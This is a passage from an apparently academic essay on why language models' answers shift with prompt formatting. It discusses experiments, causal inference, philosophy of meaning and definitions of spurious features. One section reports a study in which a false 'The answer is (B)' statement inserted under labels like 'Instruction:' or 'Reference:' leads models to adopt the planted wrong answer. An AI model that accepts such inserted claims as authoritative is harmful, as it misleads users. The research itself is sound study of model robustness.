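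Sclar and colleagues also tested chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. If accuracy varied smoothly with format, it should often rise or fall steadily along a chain. Over 24 tasks, with 300 chains for each, accuracy rose or fell steadily in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Random order would give 33.3%, because two of the six orders of three numbers are steadily rising or falling. They conclude that nobody should expect to find a good format by making one small improvement after another.

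The result is also evidence against the idea that each element of a format has its own fixed effect. If it did, changes to two different elements would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time. A rate of one-third suggests that the effect of a colon depends on the spacing and casing around it. Some of this could be noise, however, because each accuracy came from only 250 questions. Where the real differences are small, chance determines the order, which also produces a rate of one-third.

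Models also agree only weakly on which formats are good. When one format beat another for LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so for LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time and for Falcon-7B 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct agreed on 61% of pairs, although the second is a further-trained version of the first. Sclar and colleagues conclude that formats may not be inherently good or bad. (Weak agreement also bears on whether models are drawing sound inferences from formatting.)

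A model's internal state clearly encodes the format of its prompt. Sclar and colleagues took the internal state of LLaMA-2-7B just before its first answer token and trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. A model needs some of this information to lay out its answer, such as whether to begin with a space. But tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart from a two-number summary of the state also tended to have larger spreads in performance across formats. The correlation was 0.42 when prompts included one solved example and 0.56 when they included five.

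They recommend that papers comparing models report a range of scores over plausible formats. They don't ask this of developers building a product around one prompt, who can reasonably pick a format that works and keep it.

### One character between the examples

The models in that study are now old. Su and colleagues tested more recent ones, keeping the examples and the question the same but varying the character between examples. They tried 29 punctuation marks and symbols, and a line break. The results on MMLU were as follows.

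| Model | Best character and accuracy | Worst character and accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | line break, 52.0% | `&`, 33.7% | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | `!`, 80.2% | `)`, 64.2% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | `!`, 65.0% | `#`, 41.5% | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | `!`, 60.2% | `?`, 30.8% | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | `@`, 78.6% | `?`, 33.0% | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the separator character. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o was fairly steady except with one or a few very bad separators.

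The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open models' spreads ranged from 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, the spread was 29.1 points for the smaller Llama model and 40 for the larger. Su and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't fix the problem. The CommonsenseQA results support this, but the larger model was slightly steadier on the other two benchmarks.

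In one of their experiments, the separator may have mattered simply because it helped the model read the prompt, which has little to do with the source of the text. The model had to find a given key in a list of keys and values, then return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The attention score for the correct key (a measure of how much the model drew on that part of the prompt) was 25% higher with line breaks between the entries than with spaces. Spaces also occur inside entries, so they mark the boundaries poorly.

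Su and colleagues' most successful remedy fits this explanation. They added a line before the examples to tell the model which character separated them. Averaged over all the characters, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Llama-3.1-70B improved almost as much on CommonsenseQA, from 52.2% to 77.8%, but the other gains were five points or less. These averages show that a typical prompt does better, but not how far apart the best and worst characters remain. For users who would rather not add this line, they recommend a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator. An exclamation mark, unlike a line break, is not an ordinary way to separate items in a list, so its success is hard to explain by what well-organised documents look like.

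### Attempts to remove the sensitivity

Seleznyov and colleagues tested several methods for reducing format sensitivity under the same conditions, on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 tasks and ten formats, and compared each method with an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples.

The best of them, Batch Calibration, needs no training. It takes the log-probability that the model gives to an answer y and subtracts the average log-probability of y over a batch of B questions in the same format:

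score(y) = log p(y | x, C) − (1/B) Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ, C)

Here x is the question and C the rest of the prompt. If a format makes "yes" more likely for every question, the subtraction cancels the effect. Batch Calibration significantly reduced spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. This suggests that formats often affect a model's output by making certain answers more likely regardless of the question.

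But the correction assumes that the answers should be roughly balanced. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that one answer was correct for 90% of questions, Batch Calibration got worse by more than any other method and fell below the ordinary prompt in their ranking. Leaning towards the common answer is useful in such tasks, and the method removes that lean along with the bias.

Another approach, Template Ensembles, averages the model's probabilities over several formats. It lowered spread on four of the eight models but reduced accuracy, because one bad format can distort the average.

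Training on varied formats did little to reduce spread. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same content in different formats, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Accuracy rose substantially, but spread fell significantly on only one model, rose on another and showed no clear change on six. Adding a penalty for giving different answers in different formats made both spread and accuracy worse than training on varied formats alone. Su and colleagues also had no success with a similar approach. They suspect this was because their training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

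In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) used different training methods to fine-tune four base models on 48 datasets, then tested the models on 11 other datasets with new kinds of task. Their prompts differed in wording and structure as well as layout, so the results concern prompt sensitivity in general. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40 to 57% of performance. Using only one prompt template in each training batch worked as well as more elaborate methods on most models. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the worst template's score from 0.210 to 0.363 on a measure of overlap with the reference answer. The weight changes computed for different templates had conflicting signs on 57 to 64% of the weights. A penalty on disagreement made the Llama models' outputs more consistent on tasks like those in training, but not on new ones.

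The largest models were less sensitive to format. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Asking the same question in several formats and taking the majority answer reduced their averages to 1.8 and 2.8. These models differ from the small ones in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size is responsible. It also doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4o, which is a maximum over 30 separators on a different benchmark.

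### Setting a format and observing one

These experiments show that the effect of formatting is often large, erratic and hard to remove, but not that a predictor would be wrong to use formatting as evidence. Formatting helps to predict training text because sources differ in how they format it. The strongest objection to the evidence argument is that this inference from formatting to source doesn't carry over to a test. In the experiments of Sclar and colleagues, a program drew the formats at random, so they provided no evidence about where a text came from.

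Causal inference has a notation for this difference. P(source | format) is the probability of a source after someone observes that a text has a certain format. P(source | do(format)) is its probability after someone sets the format from outside. In ordinary text, the source influences the format, because people who write answer keys have their own habits of layout. Setting the format breaks this link. With s for the source, c for the words and f for the format, the two posteriors are

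P(s | c, f) ∝ P(s) × P(c | s) × P(f | s, c)

P(s | c, do(f)) ∝ P(s) × P(c | s)

The second lacks the factor for the format, so it is the same for every format.

In the earlier quiz example, observing Format 1 raised the probability of an answer key from 0.2 to 0.79 and the probability of a correct answer from 0.58 to 0.82. Now suppose someone takes quiz questions from the same mixture of documents and rewrites each in a format chosen by a coin toss. The answer in the original document is then correct 58% of the time in either format. A predictor that still treats Format 1 as evidence gives a correct answer a probability of 0.82, which raises its log loss by 0.21 bits per Format 1 question. This is slightly more than the 0.18 bits per question that the same inference saved in the original documents, where the format was a real clue.

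When someone sets the format of a text, the format no longer gives evidence about the text's source. But formatting can also be part of the content, as indentation is in Python, and then it changes what should come next no matter who chose it.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related mistake. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert will learn that whichever box is opened contains the prize, which is a correct prediction about the expert. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box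 it picked contains the prize, when the real chance is one-half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the location caused it, but nothing connects the model's choice with the location. They replace P(θ | a) with P(θ | do(a)), where θ is the arrangement of the boxes and a is the choice. This drops the factor P(a | θ), just as setting a format drops P(f | s, c). They stress that the calculation requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box somehow caused the prize to be there, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice.

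The parallel with prompts is imperfect, and the difference favours the evidence argument. Ortega and colleagues apply do(·) to data that the model itself generates, and treat data from outside, such as a prompt, as ordinary observations. Their remark about planning towards a goal is a closer match. Some systems choose actions by conditioning on a desired outcome as if it had already been observed. Choosing the goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it gives false information about the situation. An experimenter who lays out a prompt like an answer key, hoping for answer-key accuracy, is doing something similar.

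### What the model can tell from the text

One reply to this objection is that a model receives only tokens, which don't show whether a writer's habits or a random-number generator produced the colon. In its training text, formats nearly always came from the sources themselves, and training penalised the model for failing to use them. Ortega and colleagues themselves note that conditioning on everything so far is optimal under log loss for passive prediction. A base model that treated every format as if someone had set it at random would predict its training text less well, so training discourages this.

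An ideal predictor could disregard format only when the text gave some sign that the format was arbitrary. Its training text probably includes some prompts from experiments. If almost nobody except an experimenter would combine a double colon with a tag in angle brackets, that combination is evidence of an experiment, and the predictor should give the format no further weight. The predictor could not identify an experiment from a common format such as "Question: … Answer: …", because ordinary documents that use such formats far outnumber experiments.

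A prompt's format can be evidence about the task even though someone chose it. An experimenter also chooses the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, and the model can infer the task from them because they were chosen to fit it. A choice is informative if it depends on what the person wants. Random formats don't depend on that, but ordinary users' formats sometimes may. Someone who pastes in a question laid out like an exam paper could well want an exam-style answer, and a model that responded to the layout would serve that user better.

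These points justify the model's inference as a prediction of text like its training text, but they are a weaker defense of its use elsewhere. The proof that formatting lowers log loss holds on average over the training distribution. It doesn't cover questions from people whose choice of colon or dash has nothing to do with the answer they need. For them, P(source | format) is irrelevant. If using it makes the model's answer worse, that is a failure for the user, even if the model calculated the probability perfectly and the evidence argument can explain the result.

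On this account, the fault lies in using a document predictor to answer questions, and a different kind of training could in principle correct it. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised learning can teach a system either to condition on data or to treat them as interventions, depending on the error signal. For formatting, a developer could give each training text a random layout while leaving its words alone. Layout would then carry no information about the source, so log loss would no longer reward the model for using it to choose the words. Fine-tuning on varied formats is a limited version of this, but the poor results so far suggest that a little of it, after a model has learned from ordinary documents, isn't enough.

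## Whether "semantically irrelevant" is a definite notion

Researchers who reformat prompts call the changes "meaning-preserving" or "semantically irrelevant". Sclar and colleagues stipulate that the original and reformatted prompts are equivalent in meaning. But "semantically irrelevant" doesn't specify what the change is irrelevant to, and whether the description is right depends on that.

### Four things a change can leave alone

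A change preserves a text's truth conditions if the text would be true in the same circumstances before and after it. A question isn't true or false, but we can check whether the same replies to it would be true. A change preserves the task if the writer is still asking for the same thing, and it preserves the correct answer if the same outputs still count as correct.

Finally, a change leaves the continuation alone if the same things follow with the same frequencies in some stated body of text. With c for the words and f₁ and f₂ for two formats, this means that

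p(y | c, f₁) = p(y | c, f₂) for every continuation y

These conditions usually hold or fail together, which may be why people use one phrase for all of them, but one can hold while another fails.

| Change | Truth conditions | Task | Correct answer | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line break separates a request from a note | same | different | different | different |
| "monday" becomes "Monday" in a text whose capitals the reader must count | same | same | different | different |
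| "Which planet is nearest the Sun?" becomes "Which planet is smallest?" | different | different | same | different |
| One digit changes in a ticket's serial number, and the question is when the doors open | different | same | same | almost the same |
| A quiz question moves from Format 1 to Format 2 | same | same | same | different |

The line break needs an illustration.

```
Summarise this note: The shop is shut. Translate it into French.
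```

```
Summarise this note: The shop is shut.
Translate it into French.
```

When everything is on one line, the last sentence could belong to the note, but on its own line it reads as a further request. The line break doesn't change the circumstances in which "The shop is shut" is true, but it does change what the writer seems to want.

The dispute is over cases like the earlier quiz question, where the right answer is the same in both formats but follows more often after Format 1. The format is irrelevant in the sense that the question and its answer stay the same, but relevant in the sense that it changes what tends to follow. Sclar and colleagues write of choices that "preserve prompt meaning and intent", which concerns truth conditions and the task. The mutual information between format and continuation measures only how much the frequencies of continuations depend on the format, so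 a positive value doesn't contradict them.

A disagreement remains about which of these things a model's output ought to depend on. The word "semantic" can't settle that.

### Frege, Goodman and Grice

Frege (1948), in *Sense and Reference*, the English translation of an 1892 essay, distinguished the object a name refers to from the name's sense, which is the way it presents that object. "Morning star" and "evening star" refer to the same planet but differ in sense. Two expressions may also share both reference and sense and differ only in the ideas they call up in a reader. Frege included the "coloring and shading" of poetry among these differences. He thought that colouring was not objective, and that a translation could properly differ from its original only in this respect. "Dog" and "cur", an example from his later writing, differ in colouring.

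Frege also noted that two signs may differ only in shape, not in how they designate anything. Exchanging one for the other then doesn't change what a reader can learn from the sentence. A colon and a dash after "Question" look like such a pair.

On Frege's account, then, the choice between a colon and a dash doesn't change the thought that a sentence expresses. But he also observed that words in quotation marks refer to words instead of their usual objects, as when we say that "cur" begins with a "c" and "dog" does not. A next-token predictor treats all text in much the same way, because it assigns probabilities to strings of signs. Differences in shape or colouring can therefore affect its predictions. These differences can also be measured, for example by counting the words that follow "cur" in a corpus, even though readers may disagree about the image the word evokes.

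Nelson Goodman went further and denied that any two expressions have exactly the same meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949) he looked for a test of sameness of meaning that relied only on what expressions apply to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, so a simple version of the test would make them synonyms. Goodman therefore also compared what compounds containing the words apply to. Some unicorn-pictures are not centaur-pictures, so the two words differ in meaning.

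No pair of expressions passes this stricter test. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description, and a similar phrase can be constructed for any pair. Goodman accepted the result and treated synonymy as a matter of degree. If only uninteresting compounds separate two expressions, they are more alike in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur".

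*A reconception of meaning* disputes Goodman's proof that no two expressions match, arguing that it amounts to comparing expressions inside quotation marks, which Goodman himself ruled out. The paper recommends allowing such comparisons. If they are allowed, any change of format makes a difference, since a colon in quotation marks differs from a dash in quotation marks. If they are not, the proof doesn't show that two prompt formats fail to match. Either way, whether two formats are interchangeable depends on the contexts where someone proposes to exchange them.

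Paul Grice explained how a choice of form can convey something that truth conditions leave out. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he proposed that speakers normally follow a maxim of manner, by which they try to be clear, brief and orderly. If a reviewer writes that a singer emitted noises resembling a well-known song, instead of writing that she sang it, readers conclude that she sang badly because they assume the reviewer had a reason for avoiding the shorter wording.

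Formatting can work like this, as when someone puts a warning in capitals. The inference requires that the writer chose the form for a reason the reader can work out. Someone who types a dash after "Question" doesn't intend the reader to conclude anything about the planets, so manner gives no reason to change the answer.

The evidence argument relies on a different sense of "meaning", which Grice described in "Meaning" (1957). In this sense, spots mean measles, although nobody means anything by having them. A forum's layout habits likewise indicate where a text came from, whether or not the writer intended this. When researchers say that a colon has no meaning, they are surely thinking of what writers mean by it.

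### Where layout is part of the content

Some changes of layout alter truth conditions, tasks or correct answers outright. This Python program adds up three numbers:

```
total = 0
for n in [1, 2, 3]:
    total = total + n
    print(total)
```

It prints 1, 3 and 6. Without the four spaces before `print`, that line falls outside the loop and the program prints only 6. In C, where braces mark the extent of a loop, removing the spaces would have no effect. The effect of spaces at the start of a line therefore depends on the conventions of the text they appear in.

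Capitalization can also carry meaning. Someone translating "polish" into French might write "polir", but "Polish" requires "polonais". Writing both words as "POLISH" removes the distinction. Sclar and colleagues changed the case only of labels such as "Question" to guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. Tests that put whole questions in capitals lack that guarantee.

In a plain-text table, even the amount of white space can matter.

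```
        Won   Lost
Leeds   4
York          4
```

Suppose a plain-text table uses spacing to show that Leeds won four matches and York lost four. If software collapses each run of spaces into one, the rows become "Leeds 4" and "York 4", and they no longer show which team won its matches.

Line breaks in verse are a less clear-cut case. *Paradise Lost* opens "Of Man's first disobedience, and the fruit", and the next line begins "Of that forbidden tree". At the line break, a reader can briefly take "fruit" to mean "result", before learning that it also grows on a tree. Printing the passage as prose weakens this effect but makes no statement in it false. Frege would presumably call this a loss of colouring. But a pupil asked to discuss the line endings could not do so from the prose version.

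Nunberg (1990) argued in *The Linguistics of Punctuation* that written language has its own grammar for marks like those in these examples, so punctuation does more than record pauses and intonation. He called it text-grammar, to distinguish it from the lexical grammar that governs the words between the marks. Writers mostly know its rules without having learned them formally.

*Exploring the Role of Punctuation in Parsing Natural Text* describes one of these rules, that an explanation introduced by a colon can't contain another such explanation. In "He explained the delay: the road was icy; the bus had gone," the bus's departure may or may not be part of his explanation. Adding a second colon changes the structure of the words before it. In "He explained the delay: the road was icy; the bus had gone: nobody had asked the driver to wait," the rule requires the first explanation to end at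 the semicolon, so the bus's departure lies outside it.

Nunberg's account also gives some support to treating formats as equivalent. It distinguishes the categories of a written text from the marks that indicate them, so different marks can in principle indicate the same category. A colon and a dash after "Question" plausibly both indicate that the word is a label for what follows. That would be a principled reason to call them equivalent, but it wouldn't extend to indentation in Python or columns in a table.

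### What "spurious" means in machine learning

Sclar and colleagues call formatting a spurious feature, and machine learning has more than one formal definition of that term. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define it by correlation. They consider tasks that require understanding language, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature of the input gives any information about the correct label. With two labels,

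p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

Any departure from this is spurious, even for the word "amazing". The word occurs more often in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. The definition already depends on a purpose, since Gardner and colleagues add that using this correlation is sensible for classifying reviews accurately but a distraction when testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

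They tested whether words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels, correlate with a label more than chance would explain. A word that occurs 100 times meets their criterion if it goes with one label about 57% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough, compared with 33% by chance. They found a very large number of such words and expect more as datasets grow. (They removed punctuation before counting, so the test didn't cover colons.) By the same logic, almost any formatting choice will probably show some correlation with what follows in a large enough corpus.

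By this definition, Format 1 in the quiz example is spurious because it is informative. Sclar and colleagues assigned formats randomly in their experiments, so the formats had no correlation with the correct label and were not spurious in this sense, at least within the test. They must use "spurious" to mean that a model's answer should stay the same when the format changes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition of this kind. Let Z be a property that shouldn't affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

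f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If Z is the format of a question, X(z) and X(z′) are the same question in two layouts. A researcher can easily produce both versions, which is much harder when Z is something like the sentiment of a review.

One of their experiments comes close to a formatting change. They tossed a virtual coin for each of a set of Amazon clothing reviews and, on one outcome, replaced common words with odd strings, such as "thexxxxx" for "the". They then selected reviews so that the coin matched the review's score only 30% of the time, which made the strings a useful clue to the score. To test a classifier, they switched the strings and checked whether its predictions changed. A training penalty that made predictions independent of the coin, among reviews with the same score, reduced how often they changed to 1.4% and had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

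Relying on such a clue is risky when its correlation with the label can change. In a second experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether readers would find a review helpful, using data in which sentiment and helpfulness usually disagreed. When the two mostly agreed in the test data, a classifier trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance. The classifiers trained towards invariance did much better on this test data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

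Invariance can also discard information that would help everywhere. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, and the detail helps readers, but a predictor that is strictly invariant to sentiment has to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious when there is no such loss, meaning that once one knows Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text adds nothing about the label. They prove that in this case, under certain further conditions, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance across the settings they consider. A colon after "Question" might meet this requirement, but line breaks that help a model find an entry in a long list probably don't.

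Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a word can be informative about a label that doesn't depend on it, and uninformative about a label that does. In his example, restaurant reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are favourable. The word "pizza" is then informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentiment favourable.

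Suppose instead that reviewers use "was" and "wasn't" equally often, whatever their opinion. "Delicious" on its own then gives no information about the sentiment, because "wasn't delicious" is as common as "was delicious". Yet changing "delicious" to "disgusting" reverses it every time.

Eisenstein adds that only informative features can be spurious in the causal sense, and that not all of them are. In ordinary reviews, "delicious" is informative but not spurious in this sense, because the sentiment depends on it. Gardner and colleagues would still count its correlation with sentiment as spurious.

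Eisenstein writes that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the actors' identities. The correct quiz answer is likewise invariant to the format, which is all that the complaint about sensitivity requires. But the answer that follows in the training text is not independent of the format, and the argument that format is evidence requires only that dependence.

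None of these definitions shows that a model should ignore formatting. Veitch and colleagues treat this as a judgement that each analyst must make for a particular use. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise defines an invariance test by a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the task.

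Analysts can also misapply the term. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the correct label depends on some features that researchers call spurious. In SNLI, for example, "not" correlates with contradiction more than it should, but deleting it from a sentence usually changes what the sentence contradicts.

### One false statement under several labels

Labels such as "Reference:" and "Example:" are a borderline case. They are words, so they are not surface formatting, but prompt writers often treat them as packaging for the text that follows. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether such labels affect what a model accepts.

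Zhu and colleagues took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and picked one wrong option for each. Before the question, they inserted a statement that this option was the answer, such as "The answer is (B)", followed by the option's text. They varied the label in front of the statement and kept the statement, the question and the final instruction the same. They then counted how often the model gave the wrong option named in the statement.

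| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Wrong option given, no label | With "Instruction:" | With "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

"Reference:" led GPT-5.5 to give the wrong option 80.2% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also measured Qwen's probabilities just before the answer. The average gap corresponds to odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 for the wrong option with "Instruction:" and about 300 to 1 for the correct one with "Example:".

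A sensible reader might treat the labels differently, even though the inserted sentence has the same truth conditions under each one and the right answer to the question never changes. Frege observed that a sentence loses its usual force when an actor says it on stage, because the actor isn't claiming that it is true. "Example:" has a similar effect, since it suggests that the sentence only illustrates a type of answer and makes no claim about this question. "Instruction:" may even change the task, because a reader could take "Instruction: The answer is (B)" as an order to reply B. A model that replies B for that reason has not necessarily been misled.

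Results from nested labels fit this reading. When Zhu and colleagues put the statement under "Reference:" and nested both inside "Example:", GPT-5.5 gave the wrong option 28.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for "Reference:" alone in the same run. The effect therefore doesn't depend only on whether the word "Reference" is present.

But a meaningless label could also have a large effect. With the invented word "Zorple:", Llama gave the wrong option 88.4% of the time, 15 points more than with no label and slightly more than with "Instruction:". The meaning of "Zorple" can't justify that increase. A predictor might take any word followed by a colon as a sign of a structured document, in which statements tend to be reliable. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

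The effect also depended on the kind of question. On arithmetic word problems, which a model has to work out, GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading earlier solution.

### Whether the phrase is confused

The case against the term "semantically irrelevant" is that it can confuse irrelevance to the question and its answer with irrelevance to the continuation. A next-token predictor should ignore only what is irrelevant to the continuation. A colon is plausibly irrelevant to the question and its answer, but it doesn't follow that the colon is irrelevant to the continuation, or that a model that responds to it is defective.

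Defenders of the evidence argument can make the same mistake in reverse. They may conclude that, because a dash changes what usually follows, a different answer after a dash is not an error. But a model that names Venus as the planet nearest the Sun is wrong, however common that answer is in documents with dashes.

The phrase becomes much more definite once a writer specifies what the change is irrelevant to. *Isotropy Cliffs* adds "to humans", which identifies the readers but not whether the claim concerns their understanding, their answers or what they would write next. A claim about the continuation also needs to specify the body of text and how large a difference counts. Exact equality will almost never hold in a large corpus, so a useful claim would set a limit on the difference, perhaps in bits of log loss. Irrelevance to the continuation is then a matter of degree, as synonymy was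 for Goodman.

The best defence of the ordinary phrase "semantically irrelevant" is that people apply it consistently without any of these additions. Almost anyone would call the three prompts about the planets the same question. They would also agree about new cases, for example that an extra space after the colon doesn't change the meaning, and most programmers would agree that removing the indentation from a Python program does.

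Grice and P. F. Strawson used this kind of defence in 1956 for the distinction between statements that are true by meaning and those that are true because of facts about the world. They argued that if people agree on how to apply a distinction to new cases, it marks a real difference even if nobody can define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman had already told colleagues in a 1947 letter that he couldn't say whether a given sentence was true by meaning. A similar denial would be hard to believe in the planets example, since anyone who knows the answer can see that "Mercury" is correct in all three formats.

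Researchers who compare formats need only the answer key to stay the same, even if the prompts don't mean exactly the same thing. The benchmark setting usually makes this standard clear. Researchers could check that it holds by giving people the same questions in different formats and comparing their answers. Sclar and colleagues didn't do this. It hardly seems necessary for a change from "Question" to "QUESTION", but it would be worth doing for a double colon or a `<sep>` tag, which might make a reader wonder why the writer used it.

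## Whether a prompt selects a well-defined task

An answer can be wrong only if the prompt specifies a definite task. The question about the planets clearly does, but many test prompts are short lists of examples that fit more than one task. Most test prompts also look unlike anything in the training text, so it is unclear what even an ideal predictor should do with them.

### Three distributions over answers

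Let z be a prompt, x the question in it and y a possible continuation. The network computes the *model's distribution*, q(y | z), for any prompt that fits in its context window, even a page of random punctuation.

The *training distribution* given the prompt, p(y | z), is how often y follows z in text from the sources that the model learned from. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y | z) = p(z, y) / p(z)

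If z could never occur in such text, the numerator and the denominator are both zero, and 0/0 has no value.

The *task conditional*, p(y | x, t), is the distribution of correct answers to x given the task t. This is what the user wants. For the planets question, it gives "Mercury" a probability of 1, no matter how many websites name another planet.

A prompt always determines the model's distribution. It determines the training distribution only if the prompt could occur as text, and the task conditional only if it shows which task the user has in mind. The argument that formatting is evidence depends on comparing the model's distribution with the training distribution, while the complaint about format sensitivity depends on comparing it with the task conditional. Either position has a problem when the prompt doesn't determine the distribution used for comparison.

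### Prompts that are rare as documents

Whether p(z) is zero depends on what "training distribution" means. If it means the corpus itself, p(z) is zero for almost any test prompt longer than a few dozen words, unless the test has leaked into the corpus. If it means the process that produced the corpus, which includes all the people and programs that write text, almost any prompt has some chance of occurring, however small.

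Even ordinary texts have tiny probabilities. If a 100-token text averages three bits per token under an ideal predictor, its probability is about 2⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁹⁰, whether it is a news story or a test prompt. But news stories are common as a group, so a model that predicted them badly would have a much higher loss, even though it never sees most of them in training. Prompts with double colons and `<sep>` tags are rare even as a group, so a model could continue them in almost any way with little effect on its loss. The model has to generalise in both cases, but only news stories are common enough for training to correct bad generalisation.

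### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ask when training data determine which model is right. Their simplest example is a language in which every text is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Two rules define it. The numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b.

Now give a model the prompt abaa.

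1. The prompt breaks the rule about order, and nothing added later can repair it. No text in the language begins this way, so p(abaa) = 0 and the training distribution for the next letter is 0/0.
2. Take two models that both give the true probabilities after every possible beginning, such as aa. After abaa, one adds bb and stops, which makes three of each letter. The other stops at once.
3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each text by its probability in the language. Any text that begins with abaa has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.
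4. Both models therefore have a divergence of zero and the lowest possible log loss. More training text from the same language could never tell them apart.

(A real network gives every token at least a little probability, so it can only approach this ideal.)

Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on this language and tested them on sequences of eight letters. Only five of the 256 such sequences can begin a valid text. They checked whether the models' completions of the other 251 at least made the numbers of a's and b's equal. They also trained two more sets of models with an added penalty, which taught one set to complete these invalid prompts with equal numbers and the other with unequal numbers.

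| Training | Loss on held-out text | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid texts only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Valid texts, plus unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Valid texts, plus equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical. Models with such different behaviour do exist, but these were trained with added penalties, and ordinary training might not produce them. Even with ordinary training, though, the figure ranged from 34% to 63% across 20 runs.

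The type of network also matters. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, repeated the test with other designs. Three of them reached a loss of 0.019 and completed impossible prompts with equal numbers 30%, 38% and 44% of the time. A transformer had a slightly worse loss, 0.022, but completed them with equal numbers 66% of the time. All four followed both rules perfectly when the prompt allowed it. These accuracies are the best reached during training, which may be why this transformer did better than the earlier ones. The transformer did worse than an LSTM on two other languages, both of which required tracking whether the number of a's was even.

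Reizinger and colleagues attribute such differences to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to generalise in one way when the data allow several. The benefit of using formatting, I(Y; F | C), is an average over the combinations of words and format that occur in the training text. If a format never occurs with certain words, there is no frequency p(Y | C, F) for the model to match, and the evidence argument doesn't establish whether the format should change the answer. The model may respond as if it had inferred a source, but its low training loss is no reason to trust that inference.

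### Almost no change in loss

Few ordinary texts are strictly impossible. If every text has nonzero probability, only one distribution reaches the minimum loss exactly, and a model that reached it would be right about every prompt. Real models only come close to the minimum, which doesn't guarantee correct answers. Reizinger and colleagues construct a model that predicts almost as well as the ideal predictor but gets the answer wrong. They use the same mixture of hidden Markov models in which Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor learns from examples.

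1. Choose a number of examples, n, that is large enough for the ideal predictor to answer correctly. Collect every sequence laid out like a prompt with n examples, with a delimiter after each one at regular intervals.
2. Keep all of the ideal predictor's probabilities except those for the final answer in these sequences. If the right answer had probability a₁ and the runner-up a₂, change them to (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is a small positive number. The runner-up is now ahead. With a₁ = 0.7, a₂ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the new probabilities are 0.44 and 0.46.
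3. Work out the cost. In this example, the change adds 0.23 bits to the expected loss each time such a sequence occurs.
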